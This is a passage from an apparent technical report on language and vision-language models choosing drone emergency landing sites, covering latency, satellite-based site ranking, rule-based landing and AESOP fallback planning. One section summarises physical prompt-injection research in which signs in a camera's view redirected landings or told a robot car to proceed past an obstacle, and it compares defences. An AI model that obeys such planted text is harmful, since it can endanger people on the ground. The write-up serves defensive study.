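Sending photographs can take longer than analysing them. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* that their field radio would need about eight seconds to send one small image. At that rate, sending five crops and a close-up of the same size would take about 48 seconds per round, before any model began to answer. A good mobile connection would be much faster.

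The cloud models in their measurements answered quickly when they had to produce only a short, fixed set of fields. GPT-5.1, set to reason only briefly, took 2.4 seconds on average, although some calls to the cloud models took more than 4.7 seconds. The task was different from choosing a landing site, so the figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 25.8 seconds. Still, long reasoning and long explanations seem to account for much of the delay. Shortening them may lead to worse choices, because Ortiz and colleagues found that the models chose more reliably when the prompt asked them to explain their reasons.

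Cai and colleagues found that four small VLMs took between 2.8 and 7.6 seconds to answer on an onboard computer weighing about 180 grams. They got answers in 0.8 seconds by splitting the work between two models. One network describes the image in a few words, and a very small language model then judges whether that type of object moves and how much room the drone should give it. The drone stores the judgement and reuses it whenever it encounters the same type of object.

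In simulation, this system landed successfully on a given target among moving people in 96% of 50 trials, compared with 34% for a planner that considered only shapes and distances. When Cai and colleagues removed the reference notes and the restrictions on answer format, the success rate with the same language model fell to 6%. A small model can evidently contribute to a landing if it is given a narrow question with few possible answers, but choosing between unfamiliar roofs is a broader question.

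The same model can also be fast on one computer and useless on another. Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots*, used a VLM to guide a simulated drone through indoor corridors. They estimate the longest tolerable delay as

maximum delay = largest recoverable position error / speed

which was 2.5 metres divided by 0.5 metres per second, or five seconds. A VLM with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) averaged 3.3 seconds on a desktop graphics processor, and the drone completed every mission. On a laptop processor with half the memory, the average rose to 31.4 seconds and the drone completed only 31% of its missions.

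Designing the flight around a larger model's delay can work better than choosing the fastest model. In a companion study, *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2026), the same team damaged half of the visual markers that the drone used to navigate. Conventional software alone then failed every mission. The fastest VLM, which answered in 0.7 seconds, completed 17% of missions, and barely 1% of its answers followed the required format. The 11-billion-parameter model took 5.6 seconds per answer but completed 79%, because the drone slowed down while it waited and could fly back to where it had taken the photograph. However, a drone that is running out of power can't always slow down or go back.

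### Tests of newer models

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash now have successors, but nobody appears to have repeated the city test with the newer models. The closest evidence is *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026), which compares ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The models control a drone themselves to approach, search for or follow a target.

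The newer models still had difficulty. When Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 failed to complete an approach, it was mostly because they never reached the target. GPT-5 often reached it but didn't report that it had arrived. The models could also choose to reason for longer before moving. Removing this option raised the average success rate from 29% to 38% in two tasks that involved following a target. Part of the gain may have come from a prompt change that told the models to turn or move when stuck instead of reasoning further. Still, the result fits the problem on the highway, where the scene changed while the drone waited for an answer.

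A newer model would probably mistake pipes for birds less often. It is harder to predict whether it would avoid the highway, because GPT-5 recognised the danger there and still chose the highway, which the prompt did not forbid.

### Signs that redirect the landing

A VLM that can read is useful when a roof carries a warning, but it may also obey text that someone has put there to mislead it. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input, including text in a camera image, that the model treats as an instruction. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), from the same Santa Cruz group, tested whether a sign in view could change a drone's choice of landing site. The attacker needs no access to the drone or its software.

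In the landing test, the VLM compared two buildings, one with people on its roof and one without. Burbano and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the VLM gave the answer the attacker wanted. They also tested a small robot car with real printed signs. The car should have stopped for an obstacle, so the attack succeeded if the VLM's answer was to continue. The figures in brackets show how often each model gave the attacker's answer without any sign.

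| Test | GPT-4o | InternVL 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Landing, scenes the attacker had prepared for | 73% (0%) | 66% (16%) |
| Landing, new scenes | 71% (0%) | 52% (22%) |
| Landing, new scenes with simulated rain | 72% | 63% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 88% (4%) | 54% (17%) |
| Robot car, sign beside the obstacle | 93% (4%) | 42% (17%) |

InternVL's lower rates may not mean that it resists signs better, because it also made more mistakes without them. Burbano and colleagues say GPT-4o was more vulnerable in new scenes because it reads text better. If they are right, improving how models read could make them more vulnerable unless developers also train them to ignore such text.

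Burbano and colleagues tested the attack on simulated landing images and on a simulated drone in flight. The drone landed on the clear roof every time when there was no sign, but with a sign on the debris-covered roof, it went there in 92% of runs, even though its height and viewing angle kept changing. They did not try the attack on a real drone, but the robot car shows that printed signs can work through a real camera under different lighting. In one answer, GPT-4o described a possible collision and then told the car to proceed because of the sign.

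Burbano and colleagues left defences to future work. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested three defences on VLMs that planned the movements of a robot arm. The tests used photographs of a table with a printed note on it. Without a defence, the notes redirected GPT-4o in 27% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29% and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B in 5%.

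| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| An instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| A second call that checks the plan against the original command | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Software that covers text before the model receives the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The landing system of Ortiz and colleagues already makes a second call to the model, but only to check whether the site looks safe from close up. The sign would still be in view and would appear larger. A check like the one Samarakoon and colleagues tested would instead compare the first choice with the original instructions, but it would add another delay to every round. Text in a scene can also slow a robot's model by prompting it to reason for longer, an attack that *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) investigates.

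Covering the text was the most effective defence and needs no extra call to the VLM. Burbano and colleagues object that a robot in a public place sometimes has to read strangers' signs, such as those of a road worker directing traffic. A landing drone has less need to read, since it can recognise people, vehicles and air-conditioning units without words. But the software covers text with a plain block of colour, which on a roof could look like a clean, flat place to land. The drone would have to treat the covered area as unknown and choose a site outside it.

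## Ranking emergency landing sites from satellite images and map data

A drone that chooses a landing site from live camera images can consider only the ground in view. Hua and colleagues built a framework that searches a stored satellite or aerial photograph of a whole district, then uses map data to identify what each open space is for. They tested it on their own benchmark of images and questions, called Emergency Landing Site Selection (ELSS).

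A school playground looks flat and open in a photograph at any hour, but it is dangerous as a landing site on a weekday morning and possibly usable at midnight. To rank it, the drone needs both the current time and map data that identifies the site as part of a school.

### From a district to a ranked list

In the first stage, a neural network labels every pixel of the photograph with a type of ground. The software keeps the areas that might be suitable for landing, such as paving or bare earth. The network makes more mistakes on satellite images than on sharper aerial ones. It sometimes labels dense forest as soil, so the software checks its labels against an ordinary map.

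The second stage looks for the middle of a large open area. Around each pixel, the software takes a square of side 2*d* and adds up the suitable pixels in it, giving the pixel in column *i* and row *j* the weight

*K* = 1 − [(*i* − *d*)² + (*j* − *d*)²] / 2*d*²

The weight is 1 at the centre of the square, ½ at the middle of each side and 0 at the corners, so compact areas score higher than scattered fragments. A VLM then examines the patch around the highest-scoring pixel and accepts or rejects it. If the VLM accepts the patch, the software sets the scores around that point to zero and looks elsewhere. If the VLM rejects it, the software lowers the scores most at that point and less further out, so the search can still propose the far end of a car park when a parked lorry blocks the middle. A playground that looks empty in the satellite image would probably pass this stage whatever the time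 of day.

In the third stage, a VLM compares the accepted sites using four kinds of information:

- the image of each site
- nearby facilities such as schools, petrol stations and power lines, from the online maps OpenStreetMap or Amap
- the time, the weather and any events
- written rules, some of them from the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method that regulators use to judge the risk of a drone flight

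The map now identifies the playground as part of a school, and the VLM uses the time to judge whether children are likely to be there. It returns a ranked list of sites with a reason for each.

One of the written rules is to keep a "1:1 buffer distance from people". *sora risk assessment*, a page from Finland's transport agency, Traficom, explains that a 1:1 rule in SORA sets the minimum ground buffer around a planned flight. A drone flying at 100 metres needs at least 100 metres of buffer. But a landing drone's height falls to zero, so the rule does not determine how far from people it should touch down.

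### What the filter accepts and what it misses

Hua and colleagues tested the second stage with five VLMs, which judged patches 40 metres square in photographs of Potsdam, Germany, and Nanjing, China. The VLMs accepted 3% to 24% of randomly chosen patches and 30% to 62% of those the first stage proposed, so the first stage avoids many wasted VLM calls. But people who checked the proposed patches found only 57% suitable in Potsdam and 63% in Nanjing.

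Two measures describe how well a VLM separates the good sites from the bad:

precision = good sites accepted / all sites accepted

recall = good sites accepted / all good sites

The counts here are inferred from the published percentages, which fit 100 proposals per city. In Potsdam, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 30 sites, of which 29 were good, for a precision of 96.7%. It rejected the other 28 of the 57 good sites, so its recall was only 50.9%. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro accepted 44 of the good sites and nine bad ones.

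| Model | Potsdam: good sites accepted (of 57) | Potsdam: bad sites accepted (of 43) | Nanjing: precision | Nanjing: recall | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 44 | 9 | 86.3% | 69.8% | 78.6 |
| Grok-4.20 | 40 | 13 | 83.9% | 82.5% | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33 | 11 | 92.2% | 74.6% | 73.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 37 | 6 | 88.6% | 61.9% | 73.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 1 | 83.3% | 63.5% | 69.4 |

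F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either is low. Doubao had the highest mean F1 across the two cities, so Hua and colleagues used it for the third stage. Claude was cautious in the other city, but in Nanjing it had the lowest precision of the five models.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but recall matters more when the drone has few good sites in reach. If there is only one, a VLM with Claude's recall in Potsdam has a 49% chance of rejecting it, compared with 23% for Doubao. With five good sites and independent mistakes, the chance of rejecting all of them falls to about 3% for Claude and less than 0.1% for Doubao. The real figures are probably higher, because similar sites are likely to cause similar mistakes.

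When few sites are in reach, rejecting a good one is usually worse than accepting a bad one, because the drone has to come down anyway and its next option may be a road. The exception is a bad site with people on it, which the drone should avoid even if that means wrecking itself. The scores do not distinguish bad sites with people on them from other bad sites. GPT-5.4 lost marks in Potsdam partly for overlooking small shrubs and dried branches, which threaten the drone more than anyone on the ground. A designer could reduce the harm from wrong rejections by keeping the rejected sites as a reserve list, with any that might contain people at the bottom.

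Caution is more valuable when there are many candidate sites but most are bad. If only ten of 100 proposals were good, Doubao at its Potsdam error rates would accept about eight good sites and 19 bad ones, while Claude would accept about five good and two bad. Doubao's precision would fall from 83% in Potsdam to about 29%.

### What the map adds

For the third stage, Hua and colleagues wrote 200 queries, 100 for each city. Each query describes a situation and includes four sites, each with an image and map data. One query is set at nine on a Thursday morning with a football match nearby, and its sites include a metro depot, a scenic area and farmland. People marked the best and worst of the four sites in each query.

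Doubao labelled each site "suitable", "unsuitable" or "other", and did not have to rank them. An answer counted as right if Doubao labelled the best site suitable and the worst unsuitable, and as false if it labelled the best unsuitable or the worst suitable. The remaining answers counted as neither.

| Method | Potsdam: right | Potsdam: false | Nanjing: right | Nanjing: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
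| Full framework | 68% | 11% | 67% | 8% |
| Without map data | 40% | 28% | 44% | 27% |
| Guessing at random | 11% | 56% | 11% | 56% |

The published table gives 33% false answers for random guessing, but the definitions imply 56%, so two columns appear to be swapped. Correcting this would make the framework compare more favorably with random guessing.

Without map data, the share of right answers fell by 28 percentage points in Potsdam and 23 in Nanjing, and false answers more than doubled. A photograph may show a flat surface but not whether it belongs to a school, a depot or a farm.

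The test provides less evidence about whether the VLM uses the time well. Hua and colleagues tested the VLM without the map data, but not without the time or the events, and they report no test that compares the same playground at midnight and in the morning. The prompt also contains advice, such as avoiding scenic areas at weekends and on holidays. Some of the right answers may therefore come from rules that a person wrote, which ordinary software could apply without a VLM.

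Drone regulators already deal with the same problem. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Determining Population Density* (2026) warns that census data show where people are overnight, and tells operators to count temporary populations, including those in school playgrounds. A playground looks almost empty all day on a census map. EASA's *Guidelines on static population density data* (2025) marks types of land, such as parks, sports grounds and major stations, that are likely to hold more people than the map shows. EASA's maps have one value for each area, but later releases may add separate layers for day, night or holidays. With such layers, a drone could look up much of what it needs to know about the playground.

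### The 80 hard cases

Hua and colleagues write that most false answers came from complex queries with subtle clues about time or context, and that the false rate falls to 5% without these 80 "edge cases". They take this as evidence of high reliability in typical conditions.

The 80 hard cases make up 40% of the benchmark's 200 queries, which produced 19 false answers in total. The false rate on the other 120 queries was 5%, or six answers, so about 13 false answers came from the hard cases. That is a rate of about 16%, more than three times as high.

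Removing these cases also removes much of the reason for using a VLM. In the one failure that Hua and colleagues describe, the VLM gave too little weight to the prompt's statement that a square was "empty at 5 a.m." Like the midnight playground, the square was a normally busy place that happened to be empty. An emergency can happen at an odd hour or beside an unusual event, so the overall false rates of 11% and 8% are a better guide than 5%, and the 16% is the best available guide when the context is subtle.

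Even the hard queries were easier than a real emergency in one respect, because the prompt supplied the relevant facts. A real drone would need another system to report that a football match was on nearby. Hua and colleagues leave live feeds of traffic and weather to future work.

### Old photographs and slow answers

The second stage asks the VLM to look for vehicles and rubble, but a stored photograph shows only those present when it was taken. An empty car park may since have filled, and a field may have become a building site. The Nanjing images are also limited to 0.3 metres per pixel, so a person seen from above covers only a pixel or two. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the framework depends on the quality of other companies' satellite images. The drone would still need to check its chosen site with a camera before landing.

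They also acknowledge that slow answers from cloud models could rule out the framework when time is short, but they give no response times. Doubao accepted 53% of the proposals in Potsdam, so finding four acceptable sites would take about eight calls, and ranking them would take one more. The nine calls would take 45 seconds at five seconds each, or three minutes at 20 seconds each.

Most of this work can be done before an emergency, because land use and satellite images change slowly. Hua and colleagues suggest preparing a map of landing risk for a region in advance, which the drone could search quickly in flight. An operator who knows when the drone will fly could also rank the sites for that hour. The drone would then carry a list of approved places, much as Garmin Autoland carries a database of runways, and a person could inspect the list before take-off.

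It is unclear how much better the framework would be than simpler methods. Hua and colleagues write in their abstract that it significantly outperforms geometric methods, which look for flat and smooth ground, but they report no results for any geometric method. They compare the framework only with random choices and with a version of itself that lacks map data. Software that applied fixed rules to the same map data and clock time would be a harder comparison.

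### Explicit rules instead

*Human-Inspired Neuro-Symbolic World Modeling and Logic Reasoning for Interpretable Safe UAV Landing* gives an example of such a rule, under which a school or station is unsafe during its operating hours. The paper describes NeuroSymLand, the rule-based system from the previous section.

Before the flight, NeuroSymLand's language model uses descriptions of scenes, the existing rules and aviation guidelines to write new rules as program code. The system tries these rules on the scenes, and experts review the sites it picks and the rules behind each choice. They give feedback in ordinary language, for instance that the drone should stay further from small obstacles, and the model revises the code. This usually takes no more than two rounds.

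In flight, a small neural network labels the camera image, and other software estimates the probability that each fact about the scene is true. The strength of a rule is the product of the probabilities of the facts it depends on. Suppose the software estimates a 90% probability that a region is paved, 80% that a nearby object is a person, and 95% that the two are close together. The rule against landing near people has a strength of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. A region is eligible only after it stays free of hazards over several frames. The system ranks the eligible regions with weights that depend on the mission, and in an emergency it gives preference to those that need the least manoeuvring. The system takes roughly one second to process each image, including about 20 milliseconds to apply the rules.

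| Method | Safe choices (of 72 scenes) | Median distance to nearest obstacle | Distance exceeded in 80% of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSymLand | 61 | 120 pixels | 28 pixels |
| Same scene description, hand-written rules | 58 | 105 pixels | 41 pixels |
| PEACE (neural network that marks safe areas) | 57 | 84 pixels | 42 pixels |
| SegOpticalFlow (uses motion between frames) | 53 | 159 pixels | 51 pixels |
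| SafeUAV (small neural network) | 47 | 74 pixels | 18 pixels |
| Phi-3.5-Vision (small VLM) | 37 | 52 pixels | 13 pixels |

Hand-written rules did almost as well as those the language model drafted. NeuroSymLand's lead of three scenes is too small to show a clear advantage, and some of it may come from its use of probabilities, which the hand-written version lacked. NeuroSymLand also passed closer to obstacles in its tightest landings than the hand-written version did, possibly because it succeeded in more difficult scenes.

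Like the VLM in ELSS, Phi-3.5-Vision gave a reason for each choice. In a skateboard park, it justified its site as an "open grassy region", which did not match the scene. Hua and colleagues value such reasons because people can audit them, but did not measure how often the reasons were correct.

The tested version of NeuroSymLand would reject a playground full of children but could accept the same playground five minutes before break, because its vocabulary covers things such as paving, water, people and cars but not schools or the time of day. Its test scenes also contained few moving people or vehicles. Fixing the playground problem would take a map, a school timetable and one more rule. A language model in flight might still be better at handling events that no rule mentions, but the ELSS framework made most of its false judgements on subtle context of that kind.

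## Choosing a fallback plan while the aircraft stays safe: AESOP

The systems described so far choose where to land, but an aircraft also needs a way to fly while it waits for that choice. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a framework that accounts for this delay when planning the flight. A fast detector flags anything unusual in view, and a slower LLM selects a response. Meanwhile, a conventional planner ensures that the aircraft can still carry out the possible responses.

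### Fast detection and slow reasoning

An object detector first turns the camera image into a short text, such as a list of objects and where they are. A small language model converts this text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The software compares the new embedding *e* with stored embeddings *e*ᵢ from earlier normal flights. In its simplest form, the anomaly score is

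*s*(*e*) = −maxᵢ cos(*e*, *e*ᵢ)

The cosine is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The score is therefore low if the drone has met something similar before and high otherwise.

The software raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold *τ*. To set *τ*, it scores each normal scene against all the others and takes the smallest value that is at least as high as a chosen share of those scores, usually 95%. At that setting, about one normal scene in 20 will raise a false alarm. If *τ* is −0.95, a rooftop whose closest match has a cosine similarity of 0.98 scores −0.98 and passes, while a burning rooftop whose closest match has a similarity of 0.90 scores −0.90 and raises the alarm.

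An alarm means only that the scene is unusual. The LLM then reads the description and answers with 0 to continue or with the number of a recovery region. A recovery region is a set of states in which the aircraft can safely remain, such as being on the ground in a field or hovering in a holding area.

The detector was accurate when its record of normal scenes was broad. On written scenes for an imaginary air taxi, an embedding model with 110 million parameters classified 93% correctly as normal or unusual. GPT-4 classified 75% correctly, or 86% when it reasoned step by step. But in a driving simulator, leaving some routes' normal scenes out of the record raised a larger embedding model's false alarm rate from 5% to 19%. A drone on a new route might therefore often interrupt its flight for harmless things.

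The LLM's judgement was less reliable. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning ordered a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 82% and 28%. In this test, the models decided only whether to continue or fall back, not which region to use.

AESOP responds to a dangerous scene only if the detector flags it and the language model then recognises the danger. If the detector caught 90% of dangerous scenes and GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 82% of those, AESOP would respond to about 74% of all dangerous scenes. Newer models would probably do better at the second stage, but they cannot help with dangers the detector misses.

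The detector's advantage is speed. Sinha and colleagues say it runs 20 times a second on a small onboard computer, and their timings of its two parts work out to 18.8 times a second. GPT-4's step-by-step answers took 18.9 seconds on average, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's took 3.1 seconds.

### Keeping every option within reach

AESOP's planner uses model predictive control. It calculates a trajectory a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step, and then recalculates from the new position. Besides the normal plan, it calculates a recovery plan for each region it is keeping available. If an answer can take up to *K* time steps and each plan covers *T* steps, the recovery plans must satisfy

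*u*ⁱ(*k*) = *u*ʲ(*k*) for every step *k* up to *K*

*x*ⁱ(*T* + 1) ∈ *R*ᵢ

where *u*ⁱ is the sequence of control commands in plan *i*, *x*ⁱ is the resulting state of the aircraft, and *R*ᵢ is the recovery region. In words, all the recovery plans begin with the same commands, but each ends in its own region. The normal plan shares only its first command with them, so the drone can fly almost normally until an alarm.

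After an alarm, the drone follows the shared part of the recovery plans. Each recalculation shortens *K* and *T* by one step to account for the time already used. When the LLM answers, the drone either follows the chosen branch or returns to its task.

A simplified example shows why the plans must share their first steps. A drone flying at 2.5 metres per second covers

2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 metres

while it waits 1.5 seconds for an answer. Suppose that it has one landing zone two metres ahead and another six metres ahead. It can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s², and it must stop above the chosen zone within four seconds of the alarm.

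| What the drone does for 1.5 seconds | Distance covered | Speed at the end | Near zone still reachable? | Far zone still reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at full speed | 3.75 m | 2.5 m/s | No | Yes |
| Brakes to stop above the near zone | 2.0 m | 0.2 m/s | Yes | No |
| Brakes gently, at 1 m/s² | 2.6 m | 1.0 m/s | Yes | Yes |

Continuing at full speed or heading straight for the near zone removes one of the options before the LLM has chosen, while braking gently keeps both available. AESOP's planner finds this kind of compromise in three dimensions, so the drone usually slows down.

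Longer delays make the compromise harder. At 2.5 metres per second, the drone would cover nearly eight metres during GPT-3.5 Turbo's average response and 47 metres during GPT-4's. The planner must plan further ahead than the longest delay, and the drone must still be able to reach the recovery regions after that delay.

### Simulated and real flights

Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment. The drone had four possible recovery sites: two grassy fields, a rooftop and a car park. The team assumed the LLM would answer within 1.5 seconds and compared three planners.

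| Planner | Reached the region the LLM chose |
|---|---|
| Plans a recovery only after the LLM answers | 15% |
| Maintains recovery plans but ignores the LLM's delay | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

The 100% result shows only that AESOP could carry out the LLM's choice, whether or not that choice was right. The other two planners also continued their normal flight while they waited. The team did not test a drone that simply stopped at the alarm, which would have been a harder comparison. The assumed delay was also less than half the average they measured for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

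The researchers then flew a real drone at less than one metre per second, with a motion-capture system tracking its position. The drone had to land on a red box surrounded by clutter. Its fallbacks were to land on a blue box or hover in a holding area. The drone ignored familiar clutter, and when a keyboard triggered the detector, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly told it to continue. It diverted to the blue box when another drone occupied the red one, and to the holding area when both boxes were occupied.

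These flights show that the parts work together on real hardware, but they do not provide a failure rate, because the team describes each scenario's outcome without reporting results over many repeated flights.

AESOP also comes with a mathematical proof that the drone will reach the region the LLM chooses. The proof makes four assumptions, any of which can fail in an emergency: the planner's model of the drone is correct, at least one recovery region is reachable at the start, the drone can remain in each region, and the LLM always answers within *K* steps.

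### If the recovery regions are unsafe or unknown

In the proof, a region is safe if the aircraft can physically stay there. A drone that has landed on a roof can stay there, but the roof may be on fire. The LLM is supposed to reject such a region, but it can do so only if the scene description mentions the fire. The proof also guarantees only that at least one region is reachable during normal flight, so the LLM may have no alternative to offer.

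In AESOP's tests, engineers specified the regions in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) criticises this as too rigid for places where hazards can appear anywhere. Its successor system, FORTRESS, finds and stores landing sites during normal flight. It also has a language model list possible dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature", and prepares a fast embedding check for each. With this preparation, it no longer needs to wait for a large model after an alarm.

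| Step in FORTRESS | When it runs | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| A VLM marks possible landing sites | Normal flight | 5.8 s |
| A language model lists dangers | Normal flight or earlier | 3.7 to 15.7 s |
| Software calibrates the danger checks | Normal flight or earlier | 3.9 to 5.4 s |
| Software checks the surroundings | After the alarm | 0.01 s |
| Software plans a route | After the alarm | 1.3 s |

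In a simulated city, FORTRESS produced safe plans for landing on a roof more than 90% of the time. Ganai and colleagues also tested a modified AESOP with the same candidate roofs. Some of its plans went too close to a fire engine or a rooftop party because the modified AESOP only kept a fixed distance from objects. This comparison tests how the systems avoid hazards and provides little evidence about how they handle delay.

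One risk of preparing early is that a roof that was empty when the VLM marked it may be occupied by the time of the alarm. FORTRESS must rely on its fast checks to detect this, and their accuracy depended heavily on the embedding model. Voyage AI's model reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and dangerous scenes) of 97% on written boat scenes but only 73% on data from a real walking robot. Qwen2 reached 72% on the boat scenes and 90% on the robot data. A designer would need to know which model suits a place before an emergency happens there.

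### If the answer arrives late

For the real flights, Sinha and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 Turbo 500 queries and set *K* to 4.3 seconds, which covered 95% of the response times. The other 5% took longer, so 4.3 seconds was not a true upper bound. No answer was late during the flights, but with a 5% chance each time, the probability of at least one late answer in ten alarms is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

When an answer is late, the drone reaches the point where the plans separate before a plan has been chosen. The team left choosing a fallback automatically after a timeout to future work.

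A short test may also underestimate the delay on another day. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) measured the response times of models directing a humanoid robot. GPT-4o-mini's median was 4.4 seconds in one set-up, but its 95th percentile was 13.0 seconds. In a run with Claude that did not reuse earlier processing, the median rose from 17.6 seconds early in the session to 85.0 seconds late in it as the conversation grew. A model on a local graphics card was steadier, with a median of 1.3 seconds and a 95th percentile of 1.7 seconds. AESOP sends a separate query for each alarm, so it should avoid the slowdown from a growing conversation, but not the variation in a cloud service's response times.

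The obvious remedy is a deadline after which the aircraft takes a default action. The drone in *Fly0* (2026) follows spoken-style directions to a target. It hovers if its last valid target position is more than four seconds old, and returns home or begins an assisted landing after ten seconds without the model. In AESOP, the default would have to be one of the recovery plans that the planner has kept available.

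A default may be a poor choice, though. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) adapts AESOP's approach to a small autonomous vessel. A VLM chooses one of up to 15 short paths or tells the vessel to hold its position. The vessel also holds its position by default if the answer is late or invalid. People considered holding position acceptable in 45% of 40 harbour scenes. The majority choice from three GPT-5 answers, with the model set to reason briefly, was acceptable in 68%, though 40 scenes are too few to measure the difference precisely.

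This test also examines whether the model chooses well, which AESOP's 500 simulations did not. Nearly a third of GPT-5's choices were unacceptable, even though software had already removed paths that went too close to land or other obstacles. Models often described a hazard correctly but picked an unsuitable path.

Waiting longer for a better description brought little benefit. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 for scene understanding and took 5.7 seconds, while GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 0.87 and took 59 seconds. Christensen and colleagues also completed five runs in a real harbour. A person raised each alarm by hand, and the delay was about 30 seconds. A boat starting from rest in sheltered water can usually wait that long safely.

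### If the aircraft cannot afford to wait

Total loss of thrust immediately violates AESOP's assumptions. A multicopter without working motors cannot hover, slow its fall or steer to a landing zone. Ignoring air resistance, it falls about 11 metres in 1.5 seconds and 90 metres in 4.3 seconds. The planner's model of the aircraft is then wrong, and its recovery plans are useless. A parachute triggered by a simple failsafe would be much more useful than an LLM's answer.

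An aeroplane with a dead engine still has some time because it can glide. The light aeroplane from the start of this report loses about 56 feet in 4.3 seconds and nearly 250 feet in GPT-4's 18.9 seconds. At 3,000 feet, that may be acceptable. But the planner would need a model of gliding flight, and only fields or runways within gliding distance would count as recovery regions. A holding area would not, because the aeroplane cannot maintain its height.

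AESOP's detector might not raise an alarm for an engine failure, because in these tests its input was descriptions of objects outside the aircraft. Ordinary engine sensors would have to trigger the response. FORTRESS does not solve this problem either, because Ganai and colleagues leave robots that are already failing to future work. Both systems are better suited to an aircraft that works normally but whose destination has become unsafe.

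Even then, the scene can change during the wait. AESOP's LLM assesses the scene as it was at the moment of the alarm, so its choice would not account for a landing pad that had since become blocked or clear. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a study of simulated driving, found that stopping to wait helps only if the model keeps reassessing the scene.

Models released since AESOP still have this delay. In *DrivingBench* (2026), a real car kept moving while models decided how to drive it. The median time before a new motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 seconds for Claude Fable. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that Astra solved 23 of 54 tasks involving moving objects when the simulator paused for its answers, but 17 when the simulator kept running. Tests that pause the simulator can therefore make a model look safer than it would be in flight.

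### A wildfire drone that did not turn back

In *The Large Language Model Pilot*, Lovaco, Munjulury and Krus gave an LLM a simpler choice, with no planner to keep the options feasible. They simulated an electric drone monitoring a wildfire and used a small version of Google's Gemma model to decide whether the drone should continue or return to the runway. The prompt gave the drone's battery charge, remaining range and distance to the runway. The model answered 0 to continue or 1 to return.

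After 2,500 simulated seconds, the prompt included a distress call from firefighters who needed air support. The model sent the drone to circle above them and never chose to return. By the end of the simulation, the battery was almost empty and the drone was losing height, so it could have crashed onto the firefighters.

Lovaco and colleagues suggest that the model continued because lives were at stake. Their results do not establish this, because the model also did not choose to return in their other simulation, and the software had to force the drone home. The model may instead have failed to act on the battery figures. They also found that it could answer the same prompt differently, but did not report how often it made each choice.

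One remedy they suggest is a rule like "bingo fuel" in military aviation, the fuel level at which an aircraft must return. The rule needs only a comparison:

return if remaining range ≤ distance to runway + reserve

The prompt already contained the range and the distance, so ordinary software could have made this decision. The LLM could still decide how to help the firefighters while the drone had energy to spare, and this division of decisions is a simple form of run-time assurance.

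### LLM-Land: advice to the planner instead of a choice of plan

*LLM-Land* (Cai, Wu and Zhou, 2025), an earlier version of the landing system described above, gave the language model a narrower task. A small language model judges whether obstacles can move and sets how high the drone must stay above each one, and a predictive controller replans the route around them. The model never chooses a landing site or a recovery plan.

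The drone can therefore keep flying while the model works. AESOP's simulated drone slowed and descended while it continued towards its recovery regions, so Cai, Wu and Zhou's criticism that it must hover during the wait is too strong. Stopping for every answer would slow a drone considerably. In *AeroDASH* (2026), a simulated drone that stopped to wait for each new instruction averaged 0.15 metres per second, compared with about 1.2 for one that flew on.

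In a simulated open field, LLM-Land did about as well as the later system. It kept its advantage over the controller without a language model in more cluttered places, landing successfully in 80% of trials at a forest edge and 74% in a town, compared with the controller's 32% and 28%.

A larger language model did not necessarily help:

| Language model | Mean delay | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
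| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.5 s | 94% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1.5 s | 70% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 1.9 s | 82% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.3 s | 60% |

Cai and colleagues blame the larger Llama model's poor result on its longer delay. Delay cannot explain all the differences, because the two fastest models took almost the same time but had very different success rates. The Qwen models also made more formatting errors, which can leave a controller without a usable answer.

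The team demonstrated the system indoors with a real drone, which flew over a seated manikin and landed safely. The language model ran on a laptop connected by Wi-Fi. The flight showed that the model's output can change a real drone's route, but it did not test how the system handles moving people or a lost connection, which a drone might face in an emergency.

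## Language models commanding drones inside fixed limits: DroneServer

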